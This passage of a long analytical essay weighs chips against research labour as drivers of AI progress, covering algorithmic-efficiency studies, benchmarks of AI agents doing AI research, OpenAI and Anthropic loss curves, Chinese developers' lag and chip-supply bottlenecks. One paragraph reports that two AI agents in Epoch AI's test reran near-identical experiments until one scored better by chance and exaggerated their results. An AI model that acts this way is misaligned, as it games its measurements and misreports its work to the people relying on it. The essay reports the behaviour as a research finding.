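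The researchers started with a small modern Transformer and replaced its components one at a time, including its optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model's numbers) and its activation functions (the simple operations between layers). They measured how much extra compute each altered model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the improvements together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

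Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes. As in the comparison that Epoch AI recounts, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, here from 7.9 to 29 times. They extended these trends to the compute of a notable 2023 model, about 10^22 FLOP:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
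| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The first two changes, whose value depends on scale, account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. Better data and other changes outside the experiments could account for the remaining factor of 6.5 needed to reach 22,000.

A team with many researchers and few chips could therefore have found the Transformer but badly underestimated it, and might have missed the better balance between model size and data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 commentary, suggests that developers took until 2022 to correct that balance because the mistake mattered little in smaller runs and finding it required a series of very large ones.

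Small experiments still seem good enough for much everyday research. Transformers with and without newer components improved at almost the same rate as their size increased, so a small test would have measured the value of those components fairly well. Extra researchers could find such improvements without many more chips, although the improvements are small.

The work also extrapolates a long way, from around 10^16 FLOP to 10^22, and the largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in trends is 25% larger or smaller. But better settings for the LSTM might shrink that difference. The work also leaves out innovations after 2023, including the reasoning models that have driven much recent progress.

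Data is another gap, and it matters for the split between chips and people because developers pay human experts to write training material. The 2026 commentary argues that better data explains a large part of recent gains. Nanochat, a small modern model, costs about 1/600 as much to train as GPT-2 did in 2019, for similar performance. The commentary roughly attributes this reduction to a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. It presents these numbers only as a plausible combination, and its author claims no expertise in training language models. If they are roughly right, spending on skilled people can produce gains that spending on chips alone cannot.

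### AI systems as the researchers

Since 2026, researchers have been able to study substitution more directly by giving AI systems research problems and a fixed amount of compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures "experimental research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

Each of Jaffe and Sherburn's eight tasks, such as selecting the best training data for a small language model, allows 40 hours of computing on a single H100. The model under test describes experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries them out, so the model's programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. They recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and kept the best human attempt on each task. A model's score is its compute multiplier, which is 2 if the model needs 20 hours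 to reach a result that the expert needs 40 hours to reach.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A typical run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Among the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Recent models reach an expert's result much sooner than earlier ones, but the quality of final results has improved much more slowly. Performance with the full 40 hours doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

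Thinking longer may also replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 reason much more between experiments, it used compute 1.38 times as efficiently and cost 53% more. The interval for the efficiency ratio, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so there may have been no improvement.

These tasks are easier than frontier research because models get a fast, reliable score for every attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by half or more. The tasks also use very little compute. At $2.50 an hour, 40 hours on an H100 cost $100, about 1% of the cost of an expert's run, whereas frontier developers spend more on R&D compute than on staff. The multiplier measures time on one chip, so a multiplier of 2 does not mean a developer could get the same results from half of a large cluster.

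None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a fundamentally new component. None of the human submissions did either, so the tasks may be too short for real invention.

METR has compared AI agents with human researchers using an expenditure horizon, the budget above which people make more progress per dollar than an agent. It tested this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. After spending more than $10,000 on each agent, it estimated the agents' horizons at between zero and $3,000.

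Agents therefore found easy improvements quickly and then ran out of them. METR compares research to apple picking, with agents able to reach only the lower branches. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of an agent experiment by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which the successful changes included adjusting constants and even changing random seeds.

Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's agent runs, although METR thinks the agents ran more experiments than necessary. When AI does the research, chips for experiments can become the main expense. The human cost estimate is rough and counts only labour. The test also did not include people working with agents, which may be the most productive arrangement.

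Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities in AI research have since continued to improve rapidly and are becoming harder to measure.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 the harder problem of inventing a new training method. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the TasteVal budget, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with SDPO, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

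Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that cut the figure to 15%. Sol seems to have got there by copying older methods. Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and exaggerated their results in their reports. More compute was of little use to them because they lacked a good idea to test.

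Even GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, fell short of the paper's result, though it scored highest among the agents by partly rebuilding the method. Epoch AI compared the agents with a single successful human paper, which is a high standard because many human projects with the same budget would also fail. The test covers one problem and a few models.

Some of the most useful research has no clear score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues from two case studies that agents' success on easily checked tasks is a poor predictor of their success on the rest of AI research.

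### What chips are worth as AI takes over

If AI systems supply far more research labour while experiment compute stays the same, σ matters much more than it did for a small change in the budget. The next table starts from the same 60:40 split.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.7× | about 230× |
| 1 | 2.5× | 16× |
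| 0.5 | 1.6× | 1.7× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

If σ is 2.58, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, a developer could speed up its research greatly without buying more chips for experiments. Progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if ideas also did not become harder to find too quickly, which is the λ and β condition from the growth models. If σ is below 1, as in their other estimate, experiments soon limit research however many AI researchers there are. Research could avoid this limit only if each discovery made the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

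Better research taste is one way to make up for a shortage of experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. That is about a year and a half earlier, whereas changing the infrastructure share would shift the date by only weeks. The earlier date assumes that skill on small, well-scored tasks carries over to frontier research and that the unmeasured parts of taste, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve equally fast.

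Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports suggest a gain of about 9% per point so far, though the figure has been rising. Adding the TasteVal trend could push progress over the threshold, but only if AI directs nearly all the research. Jaffe and Sherburn find that if people still receive a third of research spending, the acceleration cannot sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget, as they probably do at leading developers today.

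Human work could also remain the limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. More efficient AI gets more research out of each chip, but the human tasks still limit the pace of research until AI can do them too. A developer in that position could gain more from hiring another good researcher than from buying another rack of chips.

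Once AI can do all the research tasks, spending on researchers becomes spending on chips, because AI researchers run on chips. In the earlier formula, a developer with a fixed human staff that loses an eighth of its experiment compute loses about 8% of its research effort. If AI does all the work and an eighth of all the developer's chips disappear, it loses an eighth of both its experiments and its researchers, so its research effort falls by 12.5%. This holds for any value of σ, provided that doubling both inputs doubles research effort.

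A larger loss of research effort doesn't necessarily mean a longer delay, because the delay also depends on how fast effort grows. A developer that loses an eighth of its research effort recovers it in about three weeks if effort grows tenfold each year, and in about six weeks if it grows threefold. The delay stays long only if the need for experiments limits research growth to the growth rate of the chip supply.

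## Observed trends, and developers with less compute

Growth models tie capability to effective training compute, and software progress to the compute that developers use for experiments. Developers' results since 2022 offer a rough check on both links, because some AI models improved a great deal while training runs barely grew, and some developers with few chips stayed close behind developers with many. These cases help show how much a smaller infrastructure share could matter, but they don't isolate the effect of compute, because companies with different amounts of it also had different staff, methods and chances to copy.

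### Growth in training runs and in software

The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, but the largest models are often not the best ones. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold yearly growth would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period. The best models' compute therefore grew at most 1.6-fold a year. Some of the biggest runs brought little improvement. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its rivals' best models on benchmarks.

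Most estimates of software progress are close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months (2.8-fold a year), Dario Amodei guessed fourfold in 2025, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated about threefold. The three measure different things, so their agreement is weaker than it looks. The last estimate starts from the price of running models at a given benchmark score, counts only open models to remove the effect of competition on prices, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. It therefore measures efficiency gains in running models, which may differ from the gains in training them.

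Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the training gains directly on a small scale. They combined openly published training recipes with public text datasets from 2019 to 2025, trained models on these combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains barely depended on each other, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

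That is well below threefold, probably in part because small runs miss some of the gains. Patel and Han argue that model research mattered mainly because it prevented failures that appear only at scale, which made very large runs possible. They expect careful data filtering to help small models more than large ones, because a small model has little room for useless text.

A developer that moved money from chips to data might therefore lose less than the growth models suggest, though it would still need chips to learn which data help. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, expects automated researchers to improve data by training models on different versions of it and comparing the results.

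Between 2023 and 2025, the training compute of the best models grew 1.6-fold a year and software improved threefold a year, so effective training compute grew a little under fivefold a year. Before that, OpenAI had raised training compute alone about 100-fold with each generation of GPT. Progress sped up between 2023 and 2025, although it should have slowed if capability depended only on the size of the final training run.

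### The speed-up of 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-5 scores 150, rose from 132 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 to 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or about 15 points a year. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. METR's time horizon, measured on different tasks, grew 40% faster from about October 2024 than before.

Epoch AI's updated scores run to March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6. That was 11.5 points above o3, which OpenAI had released almost 11 months earlier, so the pace was about 13 points a year. The faster rate had continued, with no sign of a second acceleration. Older models' scores are uncertain by ten points or more, so any exact slope is unreliable.

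Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the speed-up was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted later results. For the index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, started higher on all three measures and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

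The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It comes from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts at unusual machine learning problems and no outside tools. Epoch AI notes that the other three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such checking suits reinforcement learning, so progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

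Comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 isolates the effect fairly well. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Epoch AI's table lists the capability scores as 128 and 147. OpenAI made this gain in 11 months, but it would have taken more than two years at the pace before April 2024, roughly 8 points a year.

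Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, but o3 also uses far more compute on each answer, and OpenAI had 11 months to improve its other training methods. The comparison shows that capability can rise quickly without a better base model. The gain may still have required many chips, because reinforcement learning, the experiments that made it work and the longer answers all use them.

GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scored 150 against GPT-4.5's 137, only six months later. Growth models would suggest the opposite. Epoch AI's explanation is that until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for the training that follows it, and that new reasoning methods then made it possible to get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. By Epoch's rough numbers, a model with $200 million of pretraining and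 $2 million of later training could therefore be matched for about $22 million.

OpenAI's total use of compute still rose. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected 2025 spending on R&D compute at about $9 billion, up from $5 billion. To scale the new methods further on a larger model, OpenAI would have needed more high-quality training tasks than it had, and more experiments than it had the chips or time to run. It also faced pressure from competitors, with Anthropic ahead at coding. A smaller supply of chips in 2025 would probably have slowed OpenAI by limiting its experiments, since it had more than enough compute for the final training run.

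Developers could scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute only temporarily. It began at about 1% of pretraining compute, and one estimate has it growing tenfold every four months, so it would match pretraining within eight months. As it grew further, tripling it would come close to tripling the compute for the whole run. Epoch AI expected this to return developers to larger runs, helped by the chips that companies had kept buying while runs stayed small. The infrastructure share would then matter more than it did when developers could scale reinforcement learning tenfold without adding much to a run's total compute.

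### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's data seem to show that return. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models and proposed it as a measure that developers could share. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty about the next word (strictly, word fragment) as roughly the number of equally likely options, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss. If the logarithm is natural, a fall of 0.1 means about 10% fewer options.

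OpenAI tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 on, against a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, the seven months after the change brought as much improvement as the four years before it. The ratio depends on how METR draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of four to ten.

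A sevenfold acceleration sounds as though something extraordinary happened to chips or to research, but the scaling laws that link loss to compute allow a duller explanation. They have the form

L = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is effective training compute, L₀ is the part of the text that no model could predict, and a and b are constants. The yearly fall in loss is then b × (L − L₀) × g, where g is the yearly growth in the logarithm of C. Since L − L₀ shrinks as models improve, steady growth in compute should make the fall slow down. For the fall to speed up sevenfold, g has to rise at least sevenfold.

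If the base models' effective compute had been growing 12-fold a year before 2026, it would have had to grow 12^7-fold a year afterwards (about 36 million-fold), which is impossible. If it had been growing only 1.4-fold a year, ordinary 12-fold growth afterwards would be enough. The break could therefore be mostly a return to normal after a long period of very slow growth.

There is good evidence of a standstill in loss, which hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI probably used much of its software progress in that period to make base models smaller and cheaper to run. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later, so using far more compute still improved prediction in early 2025. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still)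 not plateauing*, interprets the whole series as evidence that pretraining had not plateaued.

The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a history that would produce the same curve. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems with a model code-named Spud. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break METR found. The model behind GPT-6.2 came five or six months later. Since outside estimates put a very large training run at three to four months, OpenAI would have had time for a few further scale-ups, possibly overlapping, using chips that had accumulated in the meantime. gw isn't certain this is what happened, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default hypothesis.

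This explanation is plausible, though GPT-4.5 doesn't fit it well, because that run did lower the loss. "Failed" may mean that the result cost too much to serve or refine. If gw is right, OpenAI's engineers determined when the break came, and the number of chips the company had by then determined how far the loss could fall. A smaller infrastructure share in 2024 and 2025 would not have changed OpenAI's loss at the time, but would have reduced the jump in 2026. The rapid fall would also end once OpenAI has used up the backlog. But if AI systems are now making pretraining research much faster, the fall should continue.

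METR has to explain why neither Epoch AI's index nor its own similar one shows a break in early 2026. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes, METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well the base model predicts and in how well the finished model uses a long answer. Benchmarks let models write at length, so scores can rise when only the second ability improves. OpenAI's progress would then have come mostly from longer, better reasoning in 2024 and 2025, and more from prediction in 2026, with the index rising throughout. METR presents the idea as a possibility, and reviews such notes less closely than its reports.

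The data have some weaknesses. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into units, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz is unsure whether the figures allow for this. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a product of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. A company may also do better on a code test by collecting more code to train on, even if its models don't improve at prediction in general.

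In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies tested on different text, so their loss levels can't be compared. Anthropic's smaller change is what one would expect if OpenAI was catching up after its standstill, but the fact that Anthropic sped up at all suggests that catching up is not the full explanation.

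Kaplan also explains why loss is an incomplete guide. It can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which at large scale raised the capability scores of Anthropic's models a lot and barely changed their loss. Lorica reports a related worry at Anthropic that, if loss were used as a speed limit, laboratories would try to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. A chip shortage could have the same effect. Developers without enough compute for a large pretraining run would look for gains in other parts of training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, and would be delayed less than a formula based on pretraining implies.

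### Anthropic's later speed-up

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for a report in November 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, measured on an internal version of Epoch AI's index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR credits most of the continuing speed-up to AI systems doing AI research, but it had to redact the evidence for that, along with most of the evidence it found most informative.

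Anthropic's compute spending had been growing about fourfold a year since 2023, so a sudden change in chip supply is an unlikely cause, although the SpaceX deal of May 2026 added a lot at once. A late 2026 comment in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024) suggests another candidate. nostalgebraist looked at each developer's best scores separately and found that the industry's 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no break in trend that year, but a similar doubling of pace in late 2025.

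Each company sped up about twofold once. nostalgebraist asks why large-scale reinforcement learning shouldn't explain Anthropic's speedup, with the gain arriving later than it did at OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speedup, because agents weren't good enough then to help much. Reinforcement learning leaves loss almost unchanged, so if Anthropic's loss really did fall faster in 2026, something else was improving. Larger pretraining runs could explain that as well as automated research could.

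If a new training method caused the break, the pace should settle at its new level, and growth in compute should matter about as much as before. If automation caused it, Cotra's arithmetic shows how large the effect on research must be. Doubling the pace of 12-fold yearly growth in effective compute means 144-fold growth a year. With chips still supplying fourfold, software has to supply 36-fold instead of threefold, which makes its growth rate 3.3 times as high. Cotra, with slightly different inputs, uses two to three times.

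Cotra calculates that if labour and experiments matter equally to software progress, labour has to become four to nine times as productive to make software progress two to three times as fast. Cotra puts the required gain at perhaps ten times by now, because the easier discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff report a productivity gain of about 12 times, which is consistent with Cotra's figure, though people are poor judges of their own speed.

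On these numbers, a one-time loss of chips would delay a developer less than before, since faster growth makes up the loss sooner. At 144-fold growth, losing an eighth of compute delays a developer by about ten days instead of three weeks. This assumes that software keeps improving at its new pace on fewer chips, which it may not, since the AI systems doing the research also run on those chips.

### Developers with fewer chips

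Chinese developers have had much less compute than the American leaders, so they are the closest thing to a natural experiment on the effect of having less compute. Epoch AI's index makes it possible to measure their lag by finding when an American developer first reached a given Chinese model's score.

| Chinese model | Release | Score | First American model at that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
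| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 125.5 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.3 | o3, April 2025 | 3 months |

These lags are rough estimates. The range around Qwen3-235B Thinking's score is 142 to 148, which would put it anywhere from six weeks to seven months behind. The gap also widens between releases. By mid-December 2025, no Chinese model on the list had clearly passed 145.3, so the leaders were about eight months ahead.

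The compute gap is harder to estimate. Z.ai and MiniMax publish their accounts, and OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024 was 23 times Z.ai's in a year and 35 times MiniMax's. The companies in the table don't publish comparable figures, and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models and owns a large cloud business, probably had more compute than either. If the true gap was only fivefold, with compute growing fourfold a year and software threefold, the simple formulas put the developer with less compute 8 months behind when its software keeps pace and 14 months behind when its software depends on its own experiments. With a 23-fold gap, the delays are 15 and 27 months.

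The observed lags are mostly shorter than any of these, and copying is the most likely reason. A follower can read published methods, study released products and train on the answers of leading models. Most of a leader's R&D compute goes to experiments, so a follower that knows which ideas worked can skip the failed experiments and match the result on a much smaller budget. Talented staff help too, as DeepSeek's record suggests. But the observed lags may understate the real gap, because leaders may hold strong models back for months before selling them, and a company can tune its models to public benchmarks.

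So a shortage that hits one follower delays it much less than the formulas imply. The same evidence is little help in estimating the effect of a shortage that hits everyone, because such a shortage would also leave followers fewer discoveries to borrow. When a capability first arrives depends on the leaders, and the lag between leaders and followers can't measure how much a shortage would slow the leaders.

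The lag of open-weight models is weak evidence of the effect of compute. OpenAI's downloadable model of August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, scored 139.6 on the index, below Chinese models that were already out, though OpenAI had far more chips than the companies that made them. OpenAI evidently chose not to release its best model. American open-weight models still trailed Chinese ones in 2026. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo, the best American model with public weights, about six.

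Some developers with plenty of chips have also done worse than their supply would suggest. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 132.7 in April 2025, two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek reached 136.5 with an updated V3. Neither is a reasoning model, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. It scored 147.4 in July 2025, and GPT-5 beat it a month later, probably with a smaller training budget. These cases suggest that differences in method can outweigh several-fold differences in compute for a year or so.

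Google DeepMind is the one case where a developer itself credits compute for a gain in capability. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had been rising with no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, and Google attributed this to more compute and more organisational investment.

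This is the direction the growth models predict, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Google increased both inputs at about the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain would have come from better organisation alone. A company also has some reason to credit its own spending. DeepMind had nearly as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and the record on Epoch AI's index still passed from DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro within a month.

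Results from inside the companies also raise doubts about what the index measures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that models complete with 80% reliability. The estimate derived from index scores and METR's tests is 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's records of real research work and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. Four months is a short period for judging a trend. If the slower pace holds, though, capabilities defined by real work will arrive later than the index suggests, and a given loss of compute will take longer to make up by that measure.

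## Supply: how quickly money becomes working chips

The delay formulas treat infrastructure spending as immediately available compute. In practice, a buyer waits for chips, a building and a power connection, and also for new chip factories if the existing ones are full. The wait is much longer for the whole industry than for one company, because one company can outbid its rivals for existing chips.

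### Lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated how lead time, roughly the time from committing money to having working chips, depends on how much a developer invests.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
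| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The short waits depend on suppliers having chips to spare. Google Cloud customers can reserve chips a few days ahead, and Meta waited six months for 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Upgrading a factory takes about two years. The chipmaker needs advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. They take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and then the chipmaker has to install them and get production running smoothly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, expects construction of a new factory in Arizona to take about three years, not counting permits and preparation.

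From the cheapest row to the most expensive, investment grows 10,000-fold, or four tenfold steps, and the lead time grows by four to five years. Edelman and Ho therefore suggest that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year. Individual projects can differ greatly from this average. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta expects its Hyperion site to take four or five years.

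The table applies to a single developer. If investors raised infrastructure's share of $1 trillion from 70% to 80%, they would add $100 billion of orders, and buyers could not get them all filled by outbidding one another. With its factories full, TSMC would have to upgrade them or build more, so much of the extra compute would arrive two to five years later.

### The trillion-dollar cluster

In mid-2025, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Edelman and Ho expect longer lead times to delay this to about 2035, which would mean growth of only 1.5-fold a year.

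The argument depends on investors expanding about tenfold at a time and checking the returns before expanding again. If each expansion takes longer to build, investors also take longer to learn whether it paid off.

The one-year rule alone adds only about 1.8 years to the lead time of a trillion-dollar project, not five, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps. The cluster would then arrive around the end of 2032. Edelman and Ho get a later date because they let the delays accumulate. Adding one extra year to the first tenfold step and two to the next gives 2033, while reaching 2035 takes about two extra years and then three. The date therefore depends heavily on how the delays add up, which they explain only briefly.

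They also think each tenfold increase might add only four months. They compare this with a central figure of eight months, although their main rule is a year. If the total delay shrinks in proportion, the cluster would be postponed by less than two years.

Edelman and Ho give several other reasons the slowdown could be milder. Investors might learn to predict returns from benchmarks instead of waiting for sales. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government that treated AI as a national emergency could pay to speed up construction. AI and robots might eventually build faster, though they call this very speculative. On the other hand, they may have missed some bottlenecks, such as the time it takes to train enough workers.

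The slowdown applies to a developer's whole stock of compute. A developer could keep making its training runs five times larger each year for another year or two by using a larger share of that stock for them and a smaller share for experiments.

### What limited chip production

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the data. TSMC makes the logic dies, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. TSMC then joins the two in a process called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before. Installation can take up to another six months, so even an order that doesn't wait in a queue may take most of a year to become working compute.

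In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding phone and computer makers, but there were almost no other buyers to outbid for packaging and HBM.

The packaging figure is stronger evidence of a shortage than the memory figure. Epoch AI compared packaging use with TSMC's estimated capacity, but compared HBM use with the value of HBM sold. Since HBM goes almost entirely into AI chips, AI chip designers would buy nearly all the HBM sold even if memory makers had idle factories.

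Other evidence supports the claim of a memory shortage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from roughly 14,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Memory became the tightest constraint in 2025, even though US export controls had just removed Chinese buyers. All three memory suppliers have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

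Advanced logic chips have become scarce too. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that TSMC was using about 70% of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025 and about 100% by the end of the year. TSMC even postponed maintenance to keep machines running, and it reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Analysts also cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because of packaging, so the packaging bottleneck has not entirely gone away.

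CNAS finds that power was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025 and that chip production replaced it in 2026. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, also said that memory was the bottleneck and that power had been one earlier. Power could be the most common limit in 2025 even though packaging and memory were also short, because that shortage limited how many chips the industry could make, while power limited how many a particular company could switch on. In late 2025, Microsoft called energy its main concern while Nvidia was selling nearly everything it could produce.

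The limits also affect each other. A company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to build factories. There are then too few chips when the power becomes available.

TSMC and the big memory makers had their own reasons for caution, and they invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom. Repeated gluts have cut the number of large memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. After the pandemic, customers ordered the same chips from several suppliers to be sure of getting some, and manufacturers built too much. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could make, but some of that demand may again be duplicate orders.

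If demand is close to three times supply, a modest fall in infrastructure spending would shorten the queue without reducing the number of chips. Cutting orders by an eighth would still leave demand at 2.6 times supply. The infrastructure share would then affect frontier AI mainly by influencing how much factory capacity chipmakers build for 2028 and later. The share excludes spending on those factories.

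Power could become the main limit again. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), computing per watt improves about as fast as computing per dollar, so the power that new chips need grows roughly in proportion to spending on them. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that gas turbine makers hesitate to expand because their industry had been flat for a decade. But Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that the United States can add enough power and that ASML's lithography machines will instead be the tightest limit by 2030.

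### Dollars, servers and compute

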